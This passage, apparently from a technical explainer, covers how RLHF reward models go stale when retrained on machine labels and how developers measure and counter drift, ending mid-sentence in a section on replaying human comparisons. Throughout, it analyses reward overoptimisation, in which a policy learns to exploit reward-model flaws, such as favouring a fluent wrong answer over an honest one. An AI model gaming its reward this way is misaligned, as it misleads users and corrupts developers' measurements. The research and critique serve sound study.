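# Anchoring retrained reward models to fixed human preference data

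## Reward models and why they are retrained

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an output and returns one number, which is higher for outputs that people would probably prefer. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for turning language models into assistants. A training run can need scores for hundreds of thousands of outputs, which is more than people can supply. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes human ratings as costly, slow and inconsistent. People therefore judge a limited sample, the reward model learns to predict their judgements, and developers train the language model (the "policy") to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. As the policy changes, its outputs stop resembling the ones people judged, so developers retrain the reward model on newer outputs. If machines label those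 outputs, the retrained model can move away from what people preferred.

### From comparisons to scores

Most people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to give consistent marks out of ten, so reward models are trained on comparisons. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, includes an example from one of its test sets. A user asks for help understanding how US presidential elections work. One answer apologizes for not knowing and suggests the user could Google it. The other claims to have done the search and describes the Electoral College in several fluent sentences, but gets the numbers wrong. It says there are 270 electors in total, but there are 538, and 270 is the majority a candidate needs. The people who made the test set marked the apology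 as better, since it is at least honest.

A training set holds many thousands of records in this form: a prompt $x$, a chosen output $y_c$ and a rejected output $y_r$. The reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model whose last layer, which predicts the next word, gives way to one that emits a single score $r(x,y)$. The Bradley–Terry model, a rule from the statistics of paired comparisons that dates from 1952, connects scores to choices:

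$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

The difference $r(x,A) - r(x,B)$ is the margin, and the right-hand side is its logistic function, written $\sigma$. A margin of 0 means even odds, a margin of 1 means that about 73% of people would choose A, and a margin of 2 means 88%. Adding five points to every score changes no prediction, because predictions depend only on differences between scores. The raw scores of two reward models are therefore not comparable until they are put on a common scale, which Bai and colleagues do by subtracting each model's mean score on a held-out set.

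Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the cross-entropy loss

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

averaged over all pairs. If the chosen output leads by 2 points, the loss is about 0.13. If it trails by 2 points, the loss is about 2.13. The slope of the loss is also steeper for pairs that the model ranks wrongly, so those pairs pull hardest on its weights, while a pair that it already ranks correctly by a wide margin has almost no effect.

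The labels are noisy, which limits how accurately any reward model can predict them. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its chat models, reports that the helpfulness reward model matched annotators on 80.7% of the pairs where they called one answer significantly better, but on 54.7% where they saw a negligible difference or were unsure, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy in the low seventies on a mixed set of pairs can therefore be respectable.

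### Training the policy

With a reward model in hand, the policy writes an output, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm (often proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) adjusts the policy so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Developers normally subtract a penalty for moving too far from the starting point. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, give the usual form:

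$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the current policy, $\pi_0$ is the policy before reinforcement learning, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over the current policy's outputs is the KL divergence, which measures, in nats, how far its output distribution has moved from that of $\pi_0$.

In practice the penalty can be very weak. Bai and colleagues set the coefficient to 0.001 and suspected that the penalty was unnecessary. Their policies typically stayed under 100 nats, so the penalty lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, and a 0.1-point difference shifts a Bradley–Terry prediction from 50% to about 52.5%. A stronger penalty would make the policy change more slowly, but it depends only on distance, so it penalizes a change that people would welcome as much as an equally large one that exploits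 a flaw in the reward model.

### How a reward model goes stale

The reward model learned from pairs that an earlier policy wrote. Reinforcement learning then pushes the policy toward whatever scores highest, which leads it to write kinds of text for which the reward model had few or no training examples. The election pair shows how badly a reward model can misjudge such text. Bai and colleagues found that their reward models strongly preferred the fluent wrong answer. They attribute this to Anthropic staff having written that answer by hand, while the training data held only text from models.

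To see the effect during training, they split their comparisons into halves, trained a reward model on each half, and trained a policy against one reward model while also scoring it with the other. The scores agreed closely up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used for training scored the policy higher than the independent one did. This is overoptimisation, in which the score rises more than quality does. The gap between the two models may understate the problem, since reward models trained on two halves of one dataset can make the same errors.

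*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives a less obvious reason why reward models go stale. A reward model gives each output a single score, and such scores cannot reproduce every pattern of human preference. For example, people may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The fitted scores are therefore a compromise that depends on which outputs were in the data. If the policy that generates the pairs changes, the best-fitting reward model changes too, even if human preferences stay the same.

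Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) give the clearest numbers in *CharacterFlywheel*, which describes chat models that Meta deployed on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger and retrained over 15 versions with new human comparisons. They tested reward models from four dates on the comparisons collected at each date. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each reward model agreed with annotators who judged replies in finished conversations.

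| Reward model's data runs to | September 2024 pairs | October pairs | November pairs | December pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 72.5 | 57.2 | 55.8 | 57.5 |
| October 2024 | 71.5 | 72.1 | 55.7 | 55.5 |
| November 2024 | 73.2 | 74.3 | 72.5 | 61.9 |
| December 2024 | 74.2 | 73.5 | 75.4 | 74.2 |

The September model had lost most of its advantage over guessing within a month of its last training data. On live conversations, where annotators chatted with the character themselves, its accuracy fell from 60.8% to between 50% and 51.3% on the later batches, which is about chance. Nie and colleagues suggest that live chat may simply be a harder task. That can't be the main explanation, because the December model scored 66.9% on the same December live chats where the September model scored 51.3%.

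The annotators judged only how engaging a reply was, not whether it was true or useful. Users and prompts also changed along with the policy from batch to batch, so some of the decline would probably have happened even with a frozen policy.

This damage occurred in the same project. The reward model scored version 12's replies higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of cases on user traffic, well above the usual 50–65%. In a live test, Meta's measure of engagement depth then fell by 2.9%. The team responded by treating any win rate above 65% as a warning.

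### One round, step by step

Retraining turns RLHF into a loop. Wolf and colleagues write one round of it as an algorithm, which in plain words runs as follows:

1. The policy from the previous round writes two outputs for each prompt in a set.
2. A person or a machine labels which output of each pair is better.
3. Developers decide what the reward model will train on: the new comparisons alone, or some mixture with comparisons from earlier rounds.
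4. They train a reward model on that data with the cross-entropy loss. The result is the refreshed reward model.
5. They choose the score that the policy will pursue, either from the refreshed reward model alone or from a combination with earlier ones.
6. They choose a starting point for the policy (often the original one, before any reinforcement learning) and train it against that score with the KL penalty.
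7. The new policy goes back to step 1.

To study the loop cheaply, Wolf and colleagues replaced the people in step 2 with a "gold" reward model of 7 billion parameters, about a hundred times the size of the smaller reward models they were training. After one round, the gold model's scores fell below zero for policies that had moved more than about 200 nats. After four rounds, each restarting the policy from its original checkpoint, scores stayed positive at the same distances. This result supports retraining, but under rather favourable conditions, because a gold model doesn't have the changing moods or disagreements of human annotators.

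A round can last a week or much less. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), the reward model updates at every training iteration because the policy's outputs keep shifting. The same loop occurs when a reward model guides an agent's search through possible actions and the agent then trains on what the search found. *RLAnything* (2026) describes a similar loop, in which a reward model judges each step of an agent's attempt at a task and the policy trains on both those judgements and the final outcome.

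### Fresh human labels, or machine labels

*RLHF Deciphered* (2024) traces repeated collection of human labels to work by Stiennon and colleagues in 2020 and to Bai and colleagues, whose 2022 paper describes the procedure in most detail. Bai's team gathered comparisons on helpfulness in three stages. The first, called "base", produced 44,000 comparisons of outputs from an initial model. For the next 52,000, the system generated several outputs at a time, usually 16, and showed crowdworkers the one that an early reward model scored highest. The last 22,000 came from policies already trained by RLHF, which the team replaced roughly every week for about five weeks. Each time, they mixed the new comparisons with the old and retrained both the reward model and the policy from scratch. They also kept several policies in use at once to vary the data, because reinforcement learning narrows the range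 of a policy's outputs.

Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting policies, but those policies also had more data and better training settings. In a controlled comparison, the team trained one policy against a reward model built from the 44,000 base comparisons and another against a reward model built from the same number drawn evenly from the three stages. Crowdworkers preferred the second policy, so the gain came from the source of the comparisons, not their number. Even the final reward model, which had trained on all three kinds of comparison, was less accurate on newer outputs: 74% on base comparisons, 70% on the 16-way selections and 67% on those from the weekly policies. As outputs improve, the differences between them get finer, so accuracy on new pairs can drop even when the reward model is not stale.

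Meta followed the same pattern for Llama 2, collecting more than 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches and training five successive versions of the policy. In 2024, the newsletter Interconnects reported six rounds of preference training for Llama 3.1 and four for Nvidia's Nemotron.

People labelled the new outputs in all of Bai and colleagues' rounds, and in Llama 2's. Human labelling is expensive. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a contract of about 500,000 dollars, with weekly deliveries over six weeks, as small. The data also quickly becomes less useful, since it works best when the pairs come from the model in training or a closely related one. Many teams therefore use machine labels, and Lambert notes that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows the balance of human and machine labels behind their newest models.

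With machine labels, a model does step 2 in later rounds, while the original human comparisons stay unchanged. In the terms of a statistical review also called *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the developer replaces the probability that a person prefers A to B with the probability that a machine does. How well this works depends on how closely the two probabilities match on outputs that no person has compared.

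Sometimes the reward model itself labels the training data for its successor. In *West-of-N* (2024), a reward model ranks several outputs to the same prompt, and its successor trains on the best and worst of them as if a person had labelled the pair. The training data includes one human comparison for every self-labelled pair. Repeating the procedure reduced the gain in accuracy on held-out human comparisons but, by the paper's measure, improved the outputs that the reward model picked as best. Both findings can be true because the held-out comparisons came from other, older outputs. A developer who saw only the fall in accuracy could not tell whether the reward model was adapting to new outputs or losing what it had learned about human preferences.

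When the human data are fixed, both leaving the reward model alone and retraining it carry risks. A reward model left alone becomes inaccurate on what the policy now writes. One that keeps updating on machine labels may lose its grounding, meaning its agreement with human judgement on both old and current outputs. If the reward model labelled the election pair in a later round, for example, it would favour the fluent wrong answer, and training on that label would widen the margin with no human label to correct the error. Loss of grounding over successive rounds is called drift, and it can take several forms.

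Researchers have five main ways to keep retrained reward models anchored to human preference data. Replay puts the original human comparisons back into the training set of each later round, sometimes with extra weight on the pairs that most resemble current outputs. Regularisation adds a penalty to the reward model's loss when its scores or weights move away from those of an earlier reward model. A frozen reference is a reward model that developers train on human comparisons and then never update, so that they can compare its scores with those of the retrained model. An ensemble scores each output with reward models from several rounds and combines the results, for instance by taking the average or minimum. Selective labelling sends people the pairs on which reward models disagree and has machines label the rest.

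## How a retrained reward model drifts and how drift is measured

A reward model can lose its grounding in four ways, and a test that catches one of them can miss the others completely.

When developers retrain a reward model only on new comparisons, its accuracy on the old ones can fall, even if the new comparisons don't contradict them. This forgetting happens because training changes the weights to fit the new comparisons, and the loss doesn't penalize errors on the old ones.

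When a reward model labels its own training pairs, training makes it more confident in its existing predictions, including the wrong ones. If another model supplies the labels, usually a large language model prompted to act as a judge, the reward model learns that model's errors instead.

The scale of the scores can also change while the rankings stay the same. If every margin doubles between two rounds, the reward model still ranks all outputs in the same order, but where it used to predict that 73% of people would choose one output over another, it now predicts 88%. When the policy is trained, doubling every score has the same effect as halving the KL coefficient $\beta$.

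### How a self-label makes an error worse

Suppose people prefer B to A, but the reward model scores A higher by 0.4. Under the Bradley–Terry model it predicts that 60% of people would choose A. In the next round the reward model labels this pair itself. A hard self-label records only that A is better, so the loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$, where $m$ is the margin in favour of A. The slope of that loss is $-(1-\sigma(m))$, and a gradient step of size 1 on the margin gives

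$$m' = 0.4 + (1 - 0.60) \approx 0.80$$

The predicted preference for A rises from 60% to 69%. Two more steps with the same label raise it to 75% and then 80%. Over those three steps the loss on the pair falls from 0.51 to 0.23, so the training curve would look like steady learning to a developer.

The error also gets harder to undo. At the start, one step on a correct human label would have moved the margin from 0.4 to about −0.2, putting B ahead. After three self-labels, the margin is 1.36, and reversing it takes two correct labels.

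Real training changes the margin by changing the model's weights, which also changes the scores of similar pairs. If the reward model ranked A first because it generally favours fluent answers, training it on its own labels for pairs like this one will strengthen that bias on other prompts too.

A soft self-label records the reward model's own prediction, here a 60% chance that A is better. With a target probability $q$, the slope of the loss with respect to the margin $m$ is $\sigma(m) - q$. Here that is 0.60 − 0.60 = 0, so the label doesn't change the model. Soft self-labels therefore neither amplify the error nor correct it. A method that improves a reward model through self-labels has to add a way of selecting pairs, a sharper target, or information from elsewhere.

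Soft labels from a different model limit how large the reward margin grows. If a judge model assigns a 70% probability that response A is better than response B, training moves the margin toward $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$ and no further. The reward model still learns the judge's errors, but the judge's confidence limits their size. Hard labels that the reward model generates itself set no such limit, because a larger margin always lowers the loss.

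### Three ways to make labels without people

Several recent methods retrain the reward model during policy training with no new human labels. They differ mainly in where the label comes from.

*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) bases its preference labels on which version of the policy wrote each answer. The policy first trains against the current reward model. The old and new versions of the policy then answer the same prompts, and the method labels the new version's answer as better. It discards a pair if the current reward model scores the newer answer below the older one by more than the standard deviation of its scores on the older policy's answers.

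The labels are correct as long as training really improved the policy. If the policy has overoptimised, its newer answers are worse and the labels are backwards, which is the problem that retraining the reward model should fix. The filter is little help, because it relies on the reward model that the policy has just learned to exploit. The method's policy-side safeguard uses the same reward model to select the checkpoint that most often beats the previous policy. In the election example from the previous section, if a policy learns to replace honest apologies with fluent wrong answers, the wrong answer is newer and scores higher, so it enters the training set as the preferred output.

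The length-corrected win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy nevertheless rose from 23.1% to 54.1% on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. The best rival iterative method reached 47.2%. Shi and colleagues also report that the updated reward model matched GPT-4o on RewardBench, a public test of reward models. But their experiment updated the reward model only once, between two rounds of policy training, so it provides little evidence about drift, which builds up over rounds.

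*The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) labels answers by comparing their scores with a predicted average. Its method, SAVE, adds a second output to the reward model that predicts, from the prompt alone, the average score of the current policy's answers. The policy then generates a group of answers. Those that score above the predicted average are labelled good and those below it bad, and a contrastive loss pushes the scores of both sets further from the average. SAVE drops a prompt if all its answers fall on the same side of the average.

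Early in training, SAVE also ignores answers whose scores are close to the average. This cut-off loosens step by step and disappears after a preset fraction of the run. Filters like this remove labels the reward model is unsure about, but they can keep wrong labels it is confident in. In the worked example, each self-label would make the wrong pair more likely to pass the filter.

Wang and colleagues argue for SAVE on theoretical grounds: a policy that maximises reward tends to find outputs on which the reward model errs, so it keeps supplying useful training examples. Their proof assumes that the reward model's training loss is sensitive to those errors. With a hard self-label, though, the loss can fall while the error grows, as it did above.

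Huang, Xia and colleagues presented R2M in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* at the International Conference on Machine Learning (2026). In each group of answers to a prompt, R2M labels the highest-scoring answer as better than the lowest-scoring one. It also gives the reward model the policy's hidden states, the internal activations that the policy computes while processing an answer. Huang and colleagues found that in the deeper layers these activations were more alike for two answers with the same preference label than for two with different labels, so they may carry some information about quality that the text-based score lacks. R2M freezes the main body of the reward model and keeps training only the scoring layer and a small module that reads the hidden states.

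R2M's loss also includes a term meant to widen the gaps between scores in a group, because late in training the policy's answers become so similar that they score about the same. Huang and colleagues say that this term acts only on genuine differences in quality, which seems too strong, because the term first rescales each group's scores to the same spread. A group whose scores differ by hundredths of a point therefore gets the same treatment as one whose scores differ by whole points in the same pattern. Huang and colleagues do show that random noise cancels out on average when two answers are equally good, but in any single group the term will amplify whatever difference the noise produced.

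One experiment removes the hidden states and trains the scoring layer on its own labels alone. With GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, this raised the Llama policy's AlpacaEval 2 score from 29.5% to 32.0%, but lowered its win rate on summaries of Reddit posts from 75.2% to 67.0%. The full method scored 35.6% on AlpacaEval 2 and 81.0% on the summaries. Self-labels may not fully explain the drop on summaries, because further training on ready-made comparisons also lowered the win rate, to 66.3%. Still, the retrained reward model clearly produced a worse policy than the frozen one on this task.

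The full method also raised the reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs from 72.3% to 77.4% with one policy and 78.6% with the other. These are large gains for a model that received no new labels. But an AI model labeled the pairs, which come from UltraFeedback, so the gains show closer agreement with that AI model. Agreement with people could have risen less or even fallen.

### What the SAVE results show about self-labels

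Wang and colleagues provide the most useful comparison because they started every method from the same 3-billion-parameter reward model and tested each on six benchmarks. One benchmark, PPE Preference, consists of comparisons that people voted on. The table gives accuracy in per cent for two policies, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-4B.

| Training of the reward model | Average of six, Qwen2.5 | Average of six, Qwen3 | PPE Preference, Qwen2.5 | PPE Preference, Qwen3 |
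|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 76.0 | 76.0 | 68.4 | 68.4 |
| Continued training on static data | 76.4 | 76.4 | 68.5 | 68.5 |
| Highest-scoring against lowest-scoring answer | 76.0 | 76.1 | 68.4 | 68.3 |
| SAVE with the group's actual mean as the average | 69.0 | 68.6 | 62.4 | 60.0 |
| SAVE | 76.7 | 77.3 | 67.5 | 68.6 |

Pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one barely helped. Wang and colleagues explain that the two answers are often equally good, so training forces the reward model to distinguish them by superficial features.

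The variant that uses the group's actual mean lost about seven points, which is surprising because SAVE's second output learns to predict that mean. One likely reason is that, unless all scores are equal, some answers in a group always score above the actual mean and others below it, so the method must label some answers bad even if all of them are excellent. With a predicted mean, a uniformly good group can fall entirely on one side, and SAVE discards it. The seemingly minor switch to the actual mean turned a small gain into severe drift, which would not have shown in the reward model's own scores.

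SAVE beat continued training by 0.3 and 0.9 points, but it isn't clear how robust those gains are. When Wang and colleagues replaced GRPO with GSPO, another reinforcement learning algorithm, the Qwen3 average fell from 77.3 to 76.5, only 0.1 points above continued training. Most of that drop came from one benchmark, JudgeBench, where the score fell from 71.4 to 68.3.

The static data in this comparison is again UltraFeedback, whose labels come from another AI model. SAVE's self-labels did slightly better than more training on those labels, but the result doesn't show whether they would do better than more training on human comparisons.

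PPE Preference, the benchmark of human votes, also gives the weakest support for SAVE. With Qwen2.5, accuracy fell from 68.4% to 67.5%. It was 67.5% and 67.6% with the two other reinforcement learning algorithms, so the drop is probably not due to chance in a single run. With Qwen3, accuracy rose to 68.6%, the smallest gain on any of the six benchmarks. The Qwen2.5 reward model therefore improved on average but agreed slightly less with human votes. Wang and colleagues note that human preference studies would be stronger evidence than the automatic benchmarks they used.

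### Does theory guarantee that self-rewarding works?

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, make the most optimistic case for training without outside labels. They study a language model that serves as both policy and reward model. Its reward for an output is the log-probability it already assigns to that output, and it trains for $T$ rounds on $n$ samples per round.

Their concern is a model that starts out unsure of itself. They measure this by $\kappa_0$, the average of one divided by the probability that the starting model gives to its own most likely answer. If that probability is always 25%, $\kappa_0$ is 4. If the model spreads its probability thinly over thousands of answers, $\kappa_0$ is in the thousands. They prove that when $\kappa_0$ is large compared with $n$, a single round can fail however clever the algorithm. Repeated rounds do much better. Up to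 logarithmic factors, the main theorem is

$$F_T \lesssim \frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\left(\sqrt{\frac{1}{nc}} + q^{T-1}\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n}}\right)$$

Here $F_T$ is the share of prompts on which the final model assigns its most likely answer a probability of at most $1-\delta$. On the right, $c$ is the lowest probability the model assigns to its top answer on any prompt in any round, and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between a top answer and the second most likely answer. The factor $q$ equals $1/\sqrt{1+\sqrt{nc}}$, which is always below 1.

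The second term in the brackets represents the influence of the poor start, and it shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. With 10,000 samples per round and $c = 0.01$, each additional round divides it by about 3.3. Fu and colleagues conclude that iteration overcomes a bad starting point and helps guard against collapse, in which a flawed model amplifies its own biases.

The theorem guarantees that the model will become confident in its own top answer, whether or not that answer is right, and it doesn't involve any human judgement. Fu and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they write that the early rounds don't aim to fit an external preference. They describe the later rounds as efficient learning, but those rounds still improve only the model's confidence in its own top answer.

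In the exact solution, each round raises every output's probability to some power greater than one, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. With a power of 2, two answers with probabilities of 60% and 40% move to 69% and 31%, and then to 84% and 16%. The hard self-label above followed nearly the same path. Raising probabilities to a power greater than one never changes their order, so only sampling error could change which answer is more likely.

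Applying this theorem to human preferences requires assuming that the model's most likely answer is usually the one people would choose. That may well be true in mathematics, where correct solutions tend to agree and wrong ones vary. Fu and colleagues cite experiments in which log-probability rewards beat trained reward models on reasoning tasks. The assumption is much less safe when a model has a systematic bias, such as favoring fluent wrong answers in the election example. In such cases, the theorem would predict that the model becomes more certain of the wrong answer.

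### How much do models forget?

The evidence on forgetting is mixed. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on one preference objective, then on another, and checked how well it retained the first. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The rise in an output's log-probability relative to a reference model acts as an implicit score, so one can still compute margins.

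The table shows how accuracy on the first objective changed when the model was trained on the second. Accuracy is the share of pairs on which the trained model favours the chosen output by a wider margin than the original model did, so 50% means no net effect.

| Dataset | First objective, then second | Margin on the first | Accuracy on the first (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | harmlessness, then helpfulness | 0.925 → 0.707 | 67.0 → 61.4 |
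| HH-RLHF | helpfulness, then harmlessness | 0.731 → 0.228 | 66.1 → 55.4 |
| HelpSteer2 | verbosity, then coherence | 4.048 → 3.776 | 86.1 → 80.1 |
| HelpSteer2 | coherence, then verbosity | 0.925 → 0.720 | 66.0 → 57.0 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | harmlessness, then helpfulness | 14.071 → 16.930 | 95.6 → 95.9 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | helpfulness, then harmlessness | 0.622 → 1.230 | 67.3 → 57.4 |
| UltraFeedback | instruction following, then honesty | 8.195 → 15.114 | 85.1 → 87.8 |
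| UltraFeedback | honesty, then instruction following | 5.331 → 13.114 | 82.4 → 84.1 |

On HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human comparisons, the model lost about a quarter of its harmlessness margin after helpfulness training. In the reverse order, it lost more than two thirds of its helpfulness margin. On UltraFeedback, training on the second objective improved results on the first. Training on instruction following alone had already raised accuracy on honesty to 84.3%, so much the same answers evidently score well under both sets of labels.

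The absence of the old comparisons from the second stage may be enough to explain the losses. Bhandari and colleagues tested whether the new objective pushed directly against the old one by comparing the gradients of the two objectives during that stage. The cosine between them stayed between −0.007 and 0.028, so the gradients were nearly at right angles, which suggests that the objectives did not directly oppose each other. Bhandari and colleagues caution that they could measure only the small set of added weights that they trained.

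Averages also hid a lot of variation between individual pairs. When the model was trained on harmlessness second on HH-RLHF, 39.3% of the helpfulness pairs improved even though the average fell, and the largest losses were on pairs that the model had previously ranked most confidently.

The study measures implicit scores in a policy across two stages of training, so it is indirect evidence about separate reward models over many rounds. Its setup closely resembles that of a team that continues training last round's reward model on new pairs. Bai and colleagues instead retrained from scratch on all their comparisons, which would probably give quite different results from the setup Bhandari and colleagues studied.

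### When margins and rankings disagree

In the PKU-SafeRLHF row of the table, the average helpfulness margin doubled after harmlessness training even though accuracy fell by ten points. The model had become much more confident about some pairs and wrong about more of them, so someone who tracked only the average margin would have concluded that the model had improved.

Average scores can mislead in the same way. Huang and colleagues observe that R2M gives consistently higher rewards than the frozen reward model and take this as a sign that its rewards are well calibrated. But a reward model's zero point and scale are arbitrary, so a higher average doesn't show that the outputs are better or the scores more accurate.

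Accuracy can't detect a change of scale, because it depends only on which output scores higher. Cross-entropy loss on held-out human comparisons can. Suppose 73% of people prefer output A to output B on every pair in a test set. A reward model that gives A a margin of 1 has an average loss of 0.58. If its margins double, accuracy stays at 73% but the loss rises to 0.66, because the reward model is now overconfident. A penalty for moving away from an earlier reward model can limit such changes during training. Scale also matters for ensembles, whose members' scores must be on a common scale before they can be combined.

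### Testing against human comparisons

The most direct test of grounding is to set aside some human comparisons from every round and never train on them. After each retraining, the developer scores the new reward model on every held-out set. A drop on old sets indicates forgetting, while a low score on the newest set means the reward model hasn't kept up with the policy. In Nie and colleagues' tests of this kind, the December model did better on the September pairs than the September model did, so there was no sign of forgetting.

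The test does need new human labels in each round, which is what teams with machine labels are trying to avoid. But a test set can be much smaller than a training set. The difficulty is that small sets give imprecise answers. If a reward model gets 70% of 1,000 pairs right, the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{1000}} \approx 0.028$$

or 2.8 percentage points either way, so its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 73%. Cutting the error to one point takes about 8,000 pairs. Most of the differences between methods in the SAVE table would be invisible on a test of 1,000.

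Testing two reward models on the same pairs measures the difference between them more precisely. With separate sets of 1,000 pairs, the difference is uncertain by about 4 points. With the same 1,000 pairs, the uncertainty falls to about 2 points if the models disagree on 10% of them. Drift of one point per round would still be too small to detect at first, but after four or five rounds it would be detectable in a comparison with the original reward model.

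Disagreement among people limits how high a reward model can score on this test. Suppose any two annotators agree on 63% of pairs, as Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers did, and that each chooses independently, with the same chance of preferring A on a given pair. Then even a perfect reward model, which always picked the answer that most people prefer, would match a single annotator's label at most about 75% of the time. A reward model with 72% accuracy might therefore be close to perfect or have a real flaw, and accuracy alone won't distinguish the two. Collecting several labels per pair helps, because the developer can see which pairs people agree on, but it multiplies the cost.

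The ceiling on accuracy probably drops in later rounds, when the policy's outputs are more alike. A developer can check whether this explains a fall in accuracy by measuring annotator agreement in each round and comparing the two trends.

Annotators can also make the same mistake as one another. If most of them miss wrong Electoral College figures in a fluent answer, a reward model that also misses them will still match their labels. A random sample of pairs also contains few of the unusual, very high-scoring outputs that reinforcement learning steers the policy toward, so average accuracy can be high while the policy exploits a rare error.

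### Gold reward models

Researchers can use a gold reward model in place of human labelers to avoid the cost of human labels. It can score any output, so researchers can plot its scores beside those of the reward model in training as the policy moves away from its starting point.

Wolf and colleagues scored the policy's answers to 2,000 held-out instructions every 300 steps over a run of 6,000 steps. This produced roughly 40,000 gold scores for one round of one run, and they repeated most of their four-round experiments with eight random seeds. No team could collect that many human judgements for a methods paper.

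Simulation is especially useful for studying self-reinforcement because the researcher knows the correct label for every pair and can count the wrong self-labels in each round. It also removes the sampling problem, since generating more test pairs takes almost no effort.

A gold model is itself a reward model, trained on a limited set of human comparisons, and it has biases. If it favours fluent wrong answers, the experiment will record no drift in a smaller reward model that learns the same bias. The gold model's scores can also become less reliable as the policy changes. A policy that has moved 200 nats from its starting point may be writing text unlike anything either reward model was trained on, which is where the experiment relies on the gold model most. Gold-model results are therefore better evidence of which of two methods drifts more than of how far either would drift from real people's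 preferences.

### Public benchmarks

Benchmarks such as RewardBench consist of fixed pairs of responses with known labels. They take few resources to run and allow comparisons between laboratories. Some also test for particular faults. RM-Bench, for instance, tests whether a reward model detects subtle differences in quality and whether style biases its scores.

A benchmark's pairs stay fixed as the policy changes, so it may detect forgetting but can miss a reward model that fails only on the current policy's outputs. Benchmarks also differ in what their labels represent. PPE Preference records people's votes, while its companion, PPE Correctness, measures whether the reward model prefers correct answers. An average over several benchmarks combines these different measures, which is how SAVE's average could rise with Qwen2.5 while agreement with human votes fell.

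Many papers also judge a reward model by the policy it produces. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard do this with a language model as the judge. The Mutual-Taught experiments used GPT-4, and the SAVE experiments used GPT-4.1-mini. These benchmarks cover the policy's current outputs but are poor at detecting inherited errors, because a reward model that drifts toward the preferences of AI judges will train a policy that scores higher with AI judges.

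### Comparing distributions of scores

Wolf and colleagues argue that average scores hide what happens among the highest-scoring outputs, which influence the policy most. They therefore compare the whole distribution of a reward model's scores with that of the gold model. First they rescale both sets of scores to a mean of zero and a variance of one. Then they compute the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a statistical distance between two distributions:

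$$\text{MMD}^2 = E[k(r,r')] + E[k(s,s')] - 2E[k(r,s)]$$

Here $r$ and $r'$ are scores from the reward model, $s$ and $s'$ are scores from the gold model, and $k$ measures how similar two scores are. It equals 1 when they are identical and falls toward 0 as they move apart. The formula adds the average similarity within each model's scores and subtracts twice the average similarity between the two models' scores. The result is zero if the two distributions are the same.

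In the experiment, the gap between average scores narrowed over the rounds. Within each round, the MMD also fell at first, but it rose again once the policy had moved far from its starting point. This happened in all four rounds, and fastest in the first. Retraining made the reward models more reliable but did not remove the mismatch on the most heavily optimised outputs.

MMD ignores which output received which score. If the gold model scores three answers −1, 0 and 1, and the reward model scores the same answers 1, 0 and −1, the rankings are opposite, but the two sets of scores are identical and the distance is essentially zero. MMD also misses any change of scale, because the scores are rescaled first. It is useful alongside a test of rankings but can't replace one.

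A developer without a gold model could still compute the MMD between the scores that this round's and last round's reward models give the same outputs, which needs no labels. A large value would show that the scores had changed, but not whether the reward model had drifted, because a model that was correctly adapting to new outputs could produce the same value.

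## Replaying the original human comparisons

Replay puts the original human comparisons back into the reward model's training data in every later round. Reusing them requires no further labelling, so the main decision is how much weight to give them relative to the new comparisons. When machine labels arrive every round, training on all the accumulated data, which is the obvious default, shrinks the human share until it can no longer correct much.

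### The mixed loss

A reward model that trains on both kinds of data minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

$$L = \lambda L_{\text{human}} + (1-\lambda) L_{\text{new}}$$

Each term is the cross-entropy loss averaged over its own dataset, and $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. The reward model is retrained only on the new comparisons at $\lambda = 0$ and only on the human ones at $\lambda = 1$. A developer can either apply the weights directly or fill a share $\lambda$ of each training batch with human pairs and leave the loss unweighted, and the effect is the same on average.

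Concatenating the datasets also sets $\lambda$ implicitly, because every pair then counts equally. Suppose a team has 20,000 human pairs and adds 20,000 machine-labelled pairs each round. The human share is 50% after one round, 33% after two, 25% after three, 20% after four and 9% after ten.

The team could instead hold $\lambda$ at 0.5. By round four there are 80,000 machine-labelled pairs, so each human pair has to count four times as much as each machine-labelled one. If the team does this by sampling, a training run of 100,000 pairs uses each human pair 2.5 times on average and leaves more than a third of the machine-labelled pairs unused. Repeating the human pairs this often can cause problems, because large reward models memorise pairs quickly.

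### How much weight overrules a machine label

Take a kind of pair on which people choose A 30% of the time, while the machine labels favour A 90% of the time. The reward model can't tell which source a label came from, so the loss is lowest when it predicts the weighted average:

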